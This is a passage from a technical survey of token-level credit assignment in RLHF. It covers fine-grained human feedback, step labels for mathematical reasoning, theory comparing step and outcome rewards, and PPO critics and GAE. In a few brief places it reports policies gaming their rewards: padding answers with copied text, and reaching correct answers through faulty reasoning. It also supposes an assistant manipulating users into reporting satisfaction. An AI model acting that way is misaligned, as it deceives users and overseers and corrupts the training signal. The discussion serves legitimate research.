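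All of these tests scored complete responses, so they do not measure whether a log-ratio identifies the right token within a response. But a reward that scores one wording above another for no good reason is unlikely to assign credit well within a response. Shaping gives RS-PPO some protection because an explicit reward model determines the total reward, so a bad log-ratio can slow or misdirect learning but cannot change which policy is best. RTO lacks this protection because its total includes the DPO reward.

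Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, accept much of the criticism but argue that the problem lies in how the log-ratio is trained, not in the log-ratio itself. Training constrains only its total over a response, leaving the parts that reinforcement learning uses "weakly identified". They instead sample solutions to reasoning problems, check the final answers automatically, and train the average log-ratio up to each token to predict whether the final answer is correct. The label for a partial solution shows only whether one continuation reached a correct answer, not whether every step so far is right. Over many samples, the model learns how often such beginnings succeed.

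A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average F1 score of 39.1 on a test of finding errors in step-by-step solutions, compared with 27.8 for a DPO reward and 25.4 for an earlier implicit model trained on the correctness of whole solutions. F1 penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Policies trained with the new rewards averaged 16.3% accuracy, compared with 14.0% for those trained with the DPO reward under the same algorithm.

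The method needs an outcome label for each response, which is easy to get for mathematics but not for poems. The success rate it learns is also specific to the policy that generated the samples. As training changes that policy, the same beginning of a response may become more or less likely to succeed, so Gao and colleagues keep updating the reward model with fresh samples.

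## Human feedback on parts of a response

Asking people which parts of a response are good or bad adds human judgement, which dividing a whole-response score among tokens does not. The extra labels can cost less than one might expect. They also change the learning problem, because they give the learner information that no method could recover from the final scores alone.

### Marking errors in answers

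Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected error marks and ordinary comparisons for the same task. A small language model, T5-large, answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Annotators read one answer per question and marked three categories of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
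- facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support
- missing information, which they could mark only for the answer as a whole

For the first two categories, annotators marked the exact words that contained each error. They rarely chose the same start and end points, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a passage contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore converted the marks into coarser labels, one per sub-sentence for relevance and one per sentence for facts. They call this choice of unit the density of the feedback.

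The same workers also compared answers in pairs, using four answers to each question. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65, while writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The marking task took longer per answer, since it covered only one answer and the comparison task covered four, but it also required workers to find the missing information in the passages and write a corrected answer.

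The researchers trained one reward model for each category. The relevance and fact models give a unit +1 if they predict no error and −1 if they predict one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a score, learned with the Bradley–Terry loss from pairs in which one answer lacked less information. PPO then trains on the following reward for each token:

$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T^k_j)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

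Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score from reward model $k$ for unit $j$, $T^k_j$ is the position of the unit's last token, and $w_k$ is the weight on that model's scores. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. If an answer explains a treaty well but gets its date wrong, the sentence with the date can now receive −0.5 for facts, however good the rest of the answer is.

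Summing rewards over units also affects answer length. About 75% of the starting model's sentences passed the fact model, so the average reward per sentence was $0.5\times(0.75-0.25)=0.25$, and another sentence of the same quality raised the total. Only about half of the sub-sentences passed the relevance model, so the average relevance reward was close to zero and padding could easily make it negative. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the fact reward, answers became 23% shorter and contained many invented facts.

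The table shows how the reward models rated answers on the test set.

| Training | Sub-sentences rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| PPO with a whole-response reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| PPO with fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These ratings favour the fine-grained policy, which was trained with the same reward models. But human annotators also found fewer errors of both kinds in its answers than in those of the whole-response policy. On 200 questions, they judged its answer more complete 19.5% of the time and less complete 9.5% of the time. The two policies were much closer in overall quality. Annotators preferred the fine-grained policy's answer on 61 questions and the other policy's on 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

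The whole-response policy also had a weak reward model, which predicted people's preferences only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model got 70.9% of its comparisons right. The experiment changed both the labels and the timing of the reward. More specific questions may be easier to answer consistently, which would be an advantage of the labels rather than the timing.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues changed only the timing of the reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier whose score $P$ runs from 0 to 1. One policy received $1-P(y)$ at the end of the continuation $y$. The other received, after each sentence, the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. These differences add up to the initial score minus $P(y)$, so the two total rewards differ only by a constant and the same policy maximizes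 both.

The sentence rewards still worked much better. The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with the final reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent. This agrees with the results for RTO and its delayed version, in which PPO learned more from earlier rewards without additional human labels. It also shows that scoring unfinished text need not be harmful if the scores are meaningful for such text.

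### Step labels in mathematics

Solutions to mathematical problems divide into steps, and a program can check the final answer. Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result, and process supervision is feedback on the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school problems.

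Their annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and picked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained false information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. This choice labelled every step, because steps before the mistake counted as correct so far and the rest as incorrect. After discarding unreliable data, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

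An outcome reward model was trained to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct, and a process reward model was trained to predict whether all steps so far were correct. Reinforcement learning with the process model treated each step as a separate episode. The policy proposed 96 possible next steps, a program kept the one with the highest score, and this repeated until the solution was complete. The policy then trained on the resulting solutions. Each step is in effect a bandit problem, with the solution so far as the context.

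The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers and, among solutions with a correct final answer, the percentage with a mistake in the reasoning. In each case the researchers sampled 96 solutions and selected one.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
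| Imitating human solutions | outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome model | outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process model | process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only final answers produced almost the same accuracy as imitating complete human solutions, but the reasoning was faulty much more often. One of the policy's solutions included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still ended with the correct answer, 12.

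In the last two rows, step labels made almost no difference, probably because the outcome model had learned to check steps without training on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels used to train it. They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. This may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The comparison was also not fully independent, because the process model's training started from the outcome model's weights.

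*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, used harder problems and far more labels. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test.

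Stopping at the first mistake made labeling about as much work as judging a solution's correctness without an answer key, since a judge must find a mistake to reject a solution. It also made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

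Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having them choose among many solutions generated by a fixed model. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. Because the process and outcome models had different training data, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used the large process model to label solutions for training smaller reward models. When the solutions were identical, training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every dataset size.

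"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the difference between its result and that of Uesato and colleagues to scale. In its experiments, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which resembles the earlier study's situation. Showing labellers mainly wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

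But Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy with their reward models. They showed that step labels improve the selection of finished solutions, and this advantage may not carry over to training.

### Step labels without people

Labelling steps by hand requires people who understand the problems, and *StepWiser* (2025) states that this is generally infeasible for larger, harder and more varied datasets. Many researchers therefore derive step labels from final answers. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the Monte Carlo method, in which a language model completes a partial solution several times. The share of completions that reach the correct answer becomes the label for the last step of the partial solution. If six of eight completions succeed, the label is 0.75.

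This replaces labellers with computation. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) sampled 15 solutions per question and eight completions per step, which is 1,200 completions per question if each solution has ten steps. OmegaPRM saves some of this work by using binary search to find the first mistake. If the correct answer is still reachable after step 5, the search moves to the later steps. A ten-step solution needs about four checks instead of ten.

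Monte Carlo labels also measure something different from correctness, since a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in solutions. Human labels worked best despite being the smallest dataset, with 264,000 examples. Labels from a language model judging each step came second, with 860,000, and Monte Carlo labels came last despite being the largest dataset. The Monte Carlo labels did well on the easy problems of GSM8K but generalised less well to hard ones.

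Step reward models that perform well on familiar problems may not do so on harder ones. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which these models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and the MATH dataset, and did worse on them than language models prompted to criticise each step.

Some recent methods require no step labels for training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution, label every step and then predict whether the solution is correct. Only the final prediction is rewarded. The step labels can improve if checking the steps helps the model make that prediction, the same mechanism that Uesato and colleagues suspected in their outcome model. The reward does not encourage accurate step labels if the model can predict whether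 the solution is correct in some other way.

Since step reward models make mistakes that a policy can exploit, researchers often combine them with a check of the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes final-answer checks as sparse but reliable when the checker is trustworthy, and step rewards as denser but potentially biased. One solution is to make the use of step rewards depend on the outcome. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a method for code, Posterior GRPO, that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct.

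### Success rates are not rewards

A Monte Carlo label estimates a Q-value, the expected total reward after taking a step and then following a fixed policy. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that using Q-values as step rewards can make the wrong policy optimal, a problem that using advantages instead avoids.

For example, suppose a problem takes two steps to solve. Method A always ends in a solution worth 0.6. Method B ends in a solution worth 1 if the second step is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model that produces the completions chooses each method half the time, and when it chooses B, it gets the second step right only 10% of the time.

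| Path | Final reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Method B, right second step | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses method A, although a correct solution by method B earns a higher reward. The first step of method B has a low Q-value because the completing model handles the method badly, and the policy doesn't recover that loss even if it does better than that model. Advantages subtract the value before each step from the value after it. The value is 0.35 at the start and 0.1 after choosing method B. The summed advantages for the two methods differ by 0.4, which equals the difference in final reward.

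When transitions are deterministic, this is potential-based shaping, and the potential is the completing model's expected reward. The best policy stays the same even if the completing model is poor. A success rate is still useful for judging how promising a partial response is, but PPO should receive the change in that rate rather than the rate itself.

### Token scores and a search through a tree

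Zhong and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for token-level feedback before introducing RTO's practical algorithm. In their Proposition 3.2, a strong language model $\pi^*$ scores each response by $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$ and each token by the logarithm of its probability, so the token scores add up to the response score. A learner submits responses, receives their scores and tries to find the highest-scoring response.

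Let $A$ be the vocabulary size and $H$ the response length. The proposition applies when at least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more, so a small $\xi$ means the judge strongly favours some response. According to the proposition, finding the best response takes $A^H$ queries with response scores but only $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ with token scores.

The proof treats the possible responses as paths through a tree. With two tokens, a and b, and three positions, there are eight responses. Suppose $\xi=1$, so the best response must have a probability of at least 1/2. The judge gives "aaa" a probability of 1/2 and "aab" 1/4. The responses beginning with "ab" have a combined probability of 1/8, and so do those beginning with "b".

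The learner first tries "baa". The score of the first token shows that "b" has a probability of 1/8. Adding tokens can only reduce the probability, so the learner discards all four responses that begin with "b". Trying "aba" eliminates both responses that begin with "ab". A third query rules out "aab", and a fourth confirms "aaa". With response scores, the first query would eliminate only "baa", and an unlucky learner would try all eight responses.

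The proposition's bound holds in this tree but is too low for longer responses. Suppose the best response has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Its total probability is about 0.60, so $\xi=1$ still satisfies the assumption and the bound is still four queries. But an unlucky learner can choose the wrong token at the first position, then at the second, and so on. Each query reveals only the first wrong token, since the tokens after it belong to a branch that the learner can discard. Finding and confirming the best response can therefore take eleven queries.

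The error in the proof is the claim that there are at most $A^{\xi+1}$ branches to eliminate, when there can be about that many at every position. Multiplying the bound by $H$ corrects the error and still leaves the bound far below $A^H$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, responses of 200 tokens, and a best response whose probability is 1%, the corrected bound is a billion queries, while $A^H$ is about $10^{940}$.

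This gap arises when the learner receives the judge's true token scores, which whole-response comparisons do not supply. Those comparisons do not determine the shaping potential, on which the elimination argument depends. If shaping subtracted 5 from the score of the first "a" and added it back at the next token, the response total would be unchanged, but a learner that discarded low-scoring branches would discard the best response. Log-probabilities avoid this problem because they are never positive, so a low running total can never rise.

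The proposition therefore compares two kinds of feedback, not the bandit and sequential descriptions of the same feedback. A learner that receives only final scores gains nothing by treating the earlier rewards as zero. A bandit learner could eliminate branches just as well if it received a list of token scores with each response. RTO infers its token rewards from the same comparisons that train an ordinary reward model, so the proposition does not explain why RTO outperforms the version with delayed rewards.

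The figure of $A^H$ also rests on the assumption that one response's score gives no information about any other's. Real reward models generalise, so they will usually give "It is Canberra" and "The answer is Canberra" similar scores.

### When final scores are enough

Jia and colleagues compared step and outcome feedback for a learner that can generalise. It has a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, or complete sequences of states and actions, collected by one policy, and it sees only the total reward of each. It fits a function that gives every step a reward, choosing the function whose sums best match the observed totals. They proved that its error in estimating the expected total reward of another policy is at most about

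$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the data-collecting policy did. For a fixed error, the data requirement grows as $H^3$, so a trajectory twice as long needs eight times as much data. Learners with step rewards also need data in proportion to coverage, so seeing only totals costs at most an additional polynomial factor in $H$.

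Step coverage can be far better than trajectory coverage. Consider a game of ten moves with two choices each, where the state records only the move number. Random play makes each choice half the time, so $C$ is at most 2, but a particular sequence of ten choices occurs only once in 1,024 games on average. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback depended on the number for whole sequences, which grows exponentially with the length of the game.

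Overestimating one step by 5 and underestimating the next by 5 still gives the correct total. The proof shows that when many routes pass through the same state, a new policy cannot exploit such errors by combining the overestimated steps. Suppose two routes lead into a state, two lead out, and the data contain all four combinations. For every total to be right, both routes in must have the same error, and both routes out must have the opposite error. The errors then cancel for any new combination as well.

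Text does not have this structure, because each state contains the entire response so far and can be reached by only one route. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for token-level language models, step coverage essentially reduces to whole-response coverage. If a new policy gives some response a probability of one half and the old one gave it one in a million, $C$ is at least 500,000. Step feedback has no better worst-case guarantee here, so the two kinds of feedback still compare nearly evenly, but the exponential improvement over earlier analyses disappears.

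If the data come from the reference model, a KL penalty limits the problem because it bounds how much more likely any response can be under the optimal policy than under the reference model. To need data that cover only the optimal policy, the learner must also be pessimistic about rewards that the data leave uncertain.

The result extends to comparisons, but with a larger error bound. If total rewards lie between 0 and $V$, the bound grows by a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, so the amount of data required grows by a factor of $V^2e^{4V}$, or about 55 when $V=1$. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential part to the Bradley–Terry model, in which comparisons between responses of very different quality nearly always have the same result and so provide little information about the size of the difference.

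Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. Their algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $H^3/\epsilon^2$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm with step rewards. The guarantee has three main conditions:

- Some single distribution of data covers every policy the learner might consider. The ratio needed for this, called coverability, multiplies the number of samples.
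- The learner's candidate functions include the true step rewards and the values of the best policy.
- The candidate functions can also represent the result of calculating values one step backwards from any of the other candidates.

When transitions are deterministic, as in writing one response, the third condition is no longer needed and the learner doesn't have to model step rewards separately. Any candidate value function then implies a total score for each response, much as log-ratios do in DPO, and the learner can fit that total directly.

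The first condition is the difficult one for text. If the learner considers a separate policy for every possible response, and each policy always writes its own response, coverability is at least the number of possible responses. The bound is still formally polynomial in $H$, but one of its factors is as large as $A^H$. The guarantee is useful only if the policies have more in common.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm fits rewards and values together. They also warn against first fitting a reward model and then exploring according to it, a procedure that resembles standard RLHF. A learner that does this can get stuck collecting data that never corrects the reward model's mistakes, and in the worst case no number of samples is enough.

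### When only step feedback will do

Learning from outcome feedback can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even in a problem with two steps and known transitions. Chen and colleagues constructed such problems with rewards that depend on $d$ unknown numbers. With step rewards, a learner can come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With only the total reward, any learner that reliably comes within 0.1 of the best policy needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$. This is consistent with their positive result, which relies on good coverage. The learner with step rewards succeeds because each reward has a simple form, which is lost when the rewards are added together.

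A simplified example shows how a sum can do this. Suppose the learner must find a hidden direction in 100 dimensions, and let $z$ measure how well its guess matches, from −1 to 1. The first step earns $z$, and the second earns $-z$, plus a bonus of $z-0.5$ if $z$ is above 0.5. The first reward rises steadily as the guess gets closer, so about 100 noise-free trials reveal the direction. But the sum of the two rewards is zero unless $z$ is above 0.5, which happens for fewer than one in a million random guesses.

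Something similar could happen with a long answer. If more technical detail makes the first half more accurate but the second half harder to follow, readers may give every version the same overall score until the writer finds one that is both accurate and clear. Separate labels for the two halves would show what each change improved and what it made worse.

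## How PPO spreads one score over many tokens

In standard RLHF, the reward model scores each response once, yet PPO can make one token more likely and the next less likely. These differences between tokens come almost entirely from the critic, so PPO's credit assignment is about as good as its critic. Researchers who tested critics on reasoning problems often found them poor at judging individual steps.

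### From a prompt to token rewards

In each round of PPO training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability the policy assigned to each token in them. The reward model then scores each finished response, the reference model computes probabilities for the same tokens, and the critic predicts a value before each token.

These four models must be in memory during training. The reward model and the reference model are frozen, while the policy and the critic are trained and need extra memory for the optimiser. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimate in *VinePPO* that the critic for a 7-billion-parameter policy needs 112 GB, which doubles PPO's memory use.

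The program next gives every token a reward. It subtracts a KL charge at each token and adds the reward model's score $R$ at the last one:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\mathbb{1}(t=T)\,R(x,y)$$

Suppose a response has four tokens, including the end marker, its score is 1.0 and $\beta=0.1$.

| Token | Log-ratio | KL charge | Token reward | Critic's value before the token |
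|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| 4 (end marker) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Token 2 gets a small bonus instead of a penalty because the policy gave it less probability than the reference model did. The rewards add up to 0.94, which is the score minus the total penalty of 0.06.

These rewards depend on the policy's own probabilities through the KL penalty, but PPO treats the rewards as constants when it computes the gradient. This is correct on average because differentiating the penalty would add a term proportional to the average gradient of $\log\pi$, which is zero since the policy's probabilities always sum to 1.

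### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO compares each prediction of the critic with the next one. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the token's reward plus the change in predicted value:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The value after the end marker is 0. If the critic were exact, the average TD error for a token would equal the token's true advantage. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from a token onwards, with weights that shrink with distance:

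$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

The second form starts at the last token and works backwards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the efficient way to compute the sum. In the example, with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the end marker's advantage is 0.40. Token 3 gets $0.35+0.95\times 0.40=0.73$, token 2 gets $-0.29+0.95\times 0.73\approx 0.40$, and token 1 gets $0.08+0.95\times 0.40\approx 0.46$.

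| Token | Reward still to come | TD error (the advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward still to come minus the critic's value estimate before the token. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the current token's TD error alone, so it reflects the text that follows only through the critic's prediction.

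The rewards still to come are almost equal for all four tokens and differ only in their KL penalties, so only the critic's predictions distinguish token 2 from the rest. The prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after the policy writes token 2, which suggests that the token was a mistake and that the response later recovered.

At $\lambda=1$, this fall does not lower token 2's advantage. It raises token 3's advantage instead, because token 3 starts from the lower value of 0.2. Token 2 gets an advantage of 0.46 and becomes more likely because the response scored well. If the critic is right, that score was luck, since continuations after token 2 earn 0.2 on average, and token 2's advantage at $\lambda=1$ would average −0.29 over many samples. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives −0.29 from a single sample, but if the critic is wrong, more samples will not correct the estimate.

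Intermediate values of $\lambda$ trade noise against this bias. For a response this short, the usual value of 0.95 gives estimates nearly as noisy as $\lambda = 1$. Token 2 has a negative advantage only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.52.

An inaccurate critic does not bias the average gradient at $\lambda=1$. Shen and colleagues give the standard proof. Raising the probability of some next tokens must lower that of others by the same total, so a quantity that depends only on the text before a token does not change the average gradient. The critic's value before the token depends only on that text. The KL penalties on earlier tokens do too, so GAE can leave them out.

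### The clipped update

PPO usually takes between one and four gradient steps on each batch, according to Lambert. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's new probability and its recorded one, and it limits how much the policy can gain by moving that ratio away from 1:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

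Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and token 3, with its advantage of 0.73, had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

The minimum in the formula keeps clipping from blocking corrections. If updates for other tokens had lowered token 3's probability to 0.07, the clipped term alone would be flat and the probability would stay there. In this case the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient pushes the probability back up.

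Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, so its baseline resets with every batch. The KL penalty instead uses the frozen reference model as its baseline throughout training. Because clipping applies to each token separately, it only loosely limits changes to whole responses. If each of 200 tokens became 1.2 times as likely, the response would become about $7\times 10^{15}$ times as likely.

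The critic learns from the same batch by minimising a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}_t\big[(V(s_t)-\hat G_t)^2\big],\qquad \hat G_t=\hat A_t+V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the targets in the example are the sums of the rewards still to come: 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 and 1.00. With $\lambda=0$, they are 0.48, 0.21, 0.55 and 1.00. Only the last of these uses the score directly, while the others use the critic's prediction one token later. The critic's task also changes during training. As *TPPO* (2026) points out, the critic estimates values for the policy that generated the batch, and each update replaces that policy.

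### Why γ is usually 1

Discounting would make a response's score depend on its length, which is one reason RLHF implementations set $\gamma=1$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, identify another problem, which comes from combining a score at the end with KL charges along the way. With discounting, the value of choosing token $y_t$ is

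$$Q(s_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{T-t}R(x,y)-\beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\mathrm{KL}_k\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at step $k$. For an early token, the score is far away and shrinks almost to nothing, but many of the charges are close and shrink little. The value then reflects mostly future KL charges instead of the quality of the response.

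Take a response of 200 tokens with a score of 1.0 and an average KL charge of 0.002 per token.

| γ | Score as seen from the first token | KL charges as seen from the first token | Value of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0.99 | 0.135 | 0.173 | −0.038 |
| 0.95 | 0.00004 | 0.040 | −0.040 |

At $\gamma=0.95$, a first token would get almost no credit for leading to a much better response, but it would get credit for keeping the next 20 or so tokens close to the reference model. This matters because the opening of a response influences everything after it.

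Yang and colleagues add that a large $\gamma$ makes values hard to learn, because they then depend on a distant and variable future. Their experiments are consistent with this. They compared their method, which learns a reward for each token, with RLPrompt, which learns from a delayed reward. Both methods wrote prompts to help a language model classify film reviews. With five-token prompts, the classifier's accuracy was 92.6% for their method and 90.5% for RLPrompt. With 20-token prompts, the accuracies were 80.9% and 65.2%. However, the comparison did not vary $\gamma$, and they had not tuned either method for long prompts.

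Setting $\lambda$ below 1 reduces the weight of a distant score, as discounting does, but only discounting changes the goal and what the critic is supposed to predict. GAE replaces the missing weight with the critic's predictions, so with an exact critic and $\gamma=1$, every value of $\lambda$ gives the right advantage on average.

### How accurate critics are

Researchers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. But the critic has to score unfinished text, which the reward model was not trained to do.

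In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this mismatch can ruin training on problems that need long reasoning. Their PPO runs used a critic copied from the reward model and $\lambda=0.95$. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy on competition mathematics fell, although the automatic answer checker gave no extra reward for short responses. The critic gave low values to early positions, apparently because the text there was so incomplete, and early tokens received advantages that were too high.

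The bias favours short responses when $\lambda$ is below 1. GAE then bases a token's advantage mainly on the real score if the response ends soon after the token, but mainly on the critic's predictions for unfinished text if the response continues for thousands of tokens. Those predictions are too low, so stopping early looks better than it is.

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the accuracy of critics more directly. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on the MATH dataset, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used a Monte Carlo estimate from 256 completions as the true value of each partial solution. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this value for at most 65% of steps, and the errors grew towards the end of a solution.

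The critic was even worse at ranking alternatives, which PPO depends on. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20% for most of training. Its explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's quality, was still high, at between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. A critic can score well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot tell good steps from bad ones within a solution.

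To test how much this matters, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic and left the rest of PPO unchanged. Their method, VinePPO, has the policy complete each partial solution nine times and uses the average result as that partial solution's value. All tokens in a reasoning step share one advantage. The value estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 70–90% of steps. Each round took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model. Overall, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one, and it finished with higher accuracy. Since the two methods differed only in their value estimates, this is strong evidence that PPO's critic was limiting the policy's accuracy.

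Researchers have done less direct testing of critics for human-preference rewards, but some earlier results suggest that these critics are inaccurate too. With an exact critic, giving the same total reward earlier in a response would leave every advantage unchanged, yet Zhong et al. and Wu et al. both trained better policies this way.

### Repairing critics for long responses

VC-PPO, by Yuan and colleagues, changes PPO in two ways. Before reinforcement learning begins, it trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy until the critic's predictions settle, which removes the mismatch inherited from the reward model. It then keeps $\lambda$ at 0.95 for the policy's advantages but sets it to 1 for the critic's targets, so the critic learns from the actual final score at every position. At 0.95, the final score would have a weight of only about 0.00004 in the target 200 tokens earlier, and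 the rest of the target would come from the critic's own predictions. Together, the two changes raised accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6% to 49.0%.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use values learned with a different $\lambda$ without adding bias. This holds for the value that GAE subtracts before each token. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, however, the advantage also includes value predictions for later text. Better training makes these predictions more accurate, but any remaining error biases the update.

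A fixed $\lambda$ also suits some response lengths better than others. *VAPO*, a successor to VC-PPO from 2025, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the number of tokens $T$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

The real outcome then has a weight of at least about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at every position in a long response. For $\alpha=0.5$, this minimum is about 0.14 whether the response has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists this length-dependent $\lambda$ among four changes that *VAPO* (2025) made to VC-PPO. Another changed PPO's symmetric clipping range, which limits how much the probability of initially unlikely tokens can increase.

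More training on real outcomes does not solve every problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's predictions with the results of 128 to 256 continuations from points along each response. The true chance of success often jumped or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. They call this value flattening and attribute it partly to the critic's loss. With $\lambda=1$ and no KL charges, every position in a response has the same target $R$, and the loss splits into two parts:

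$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

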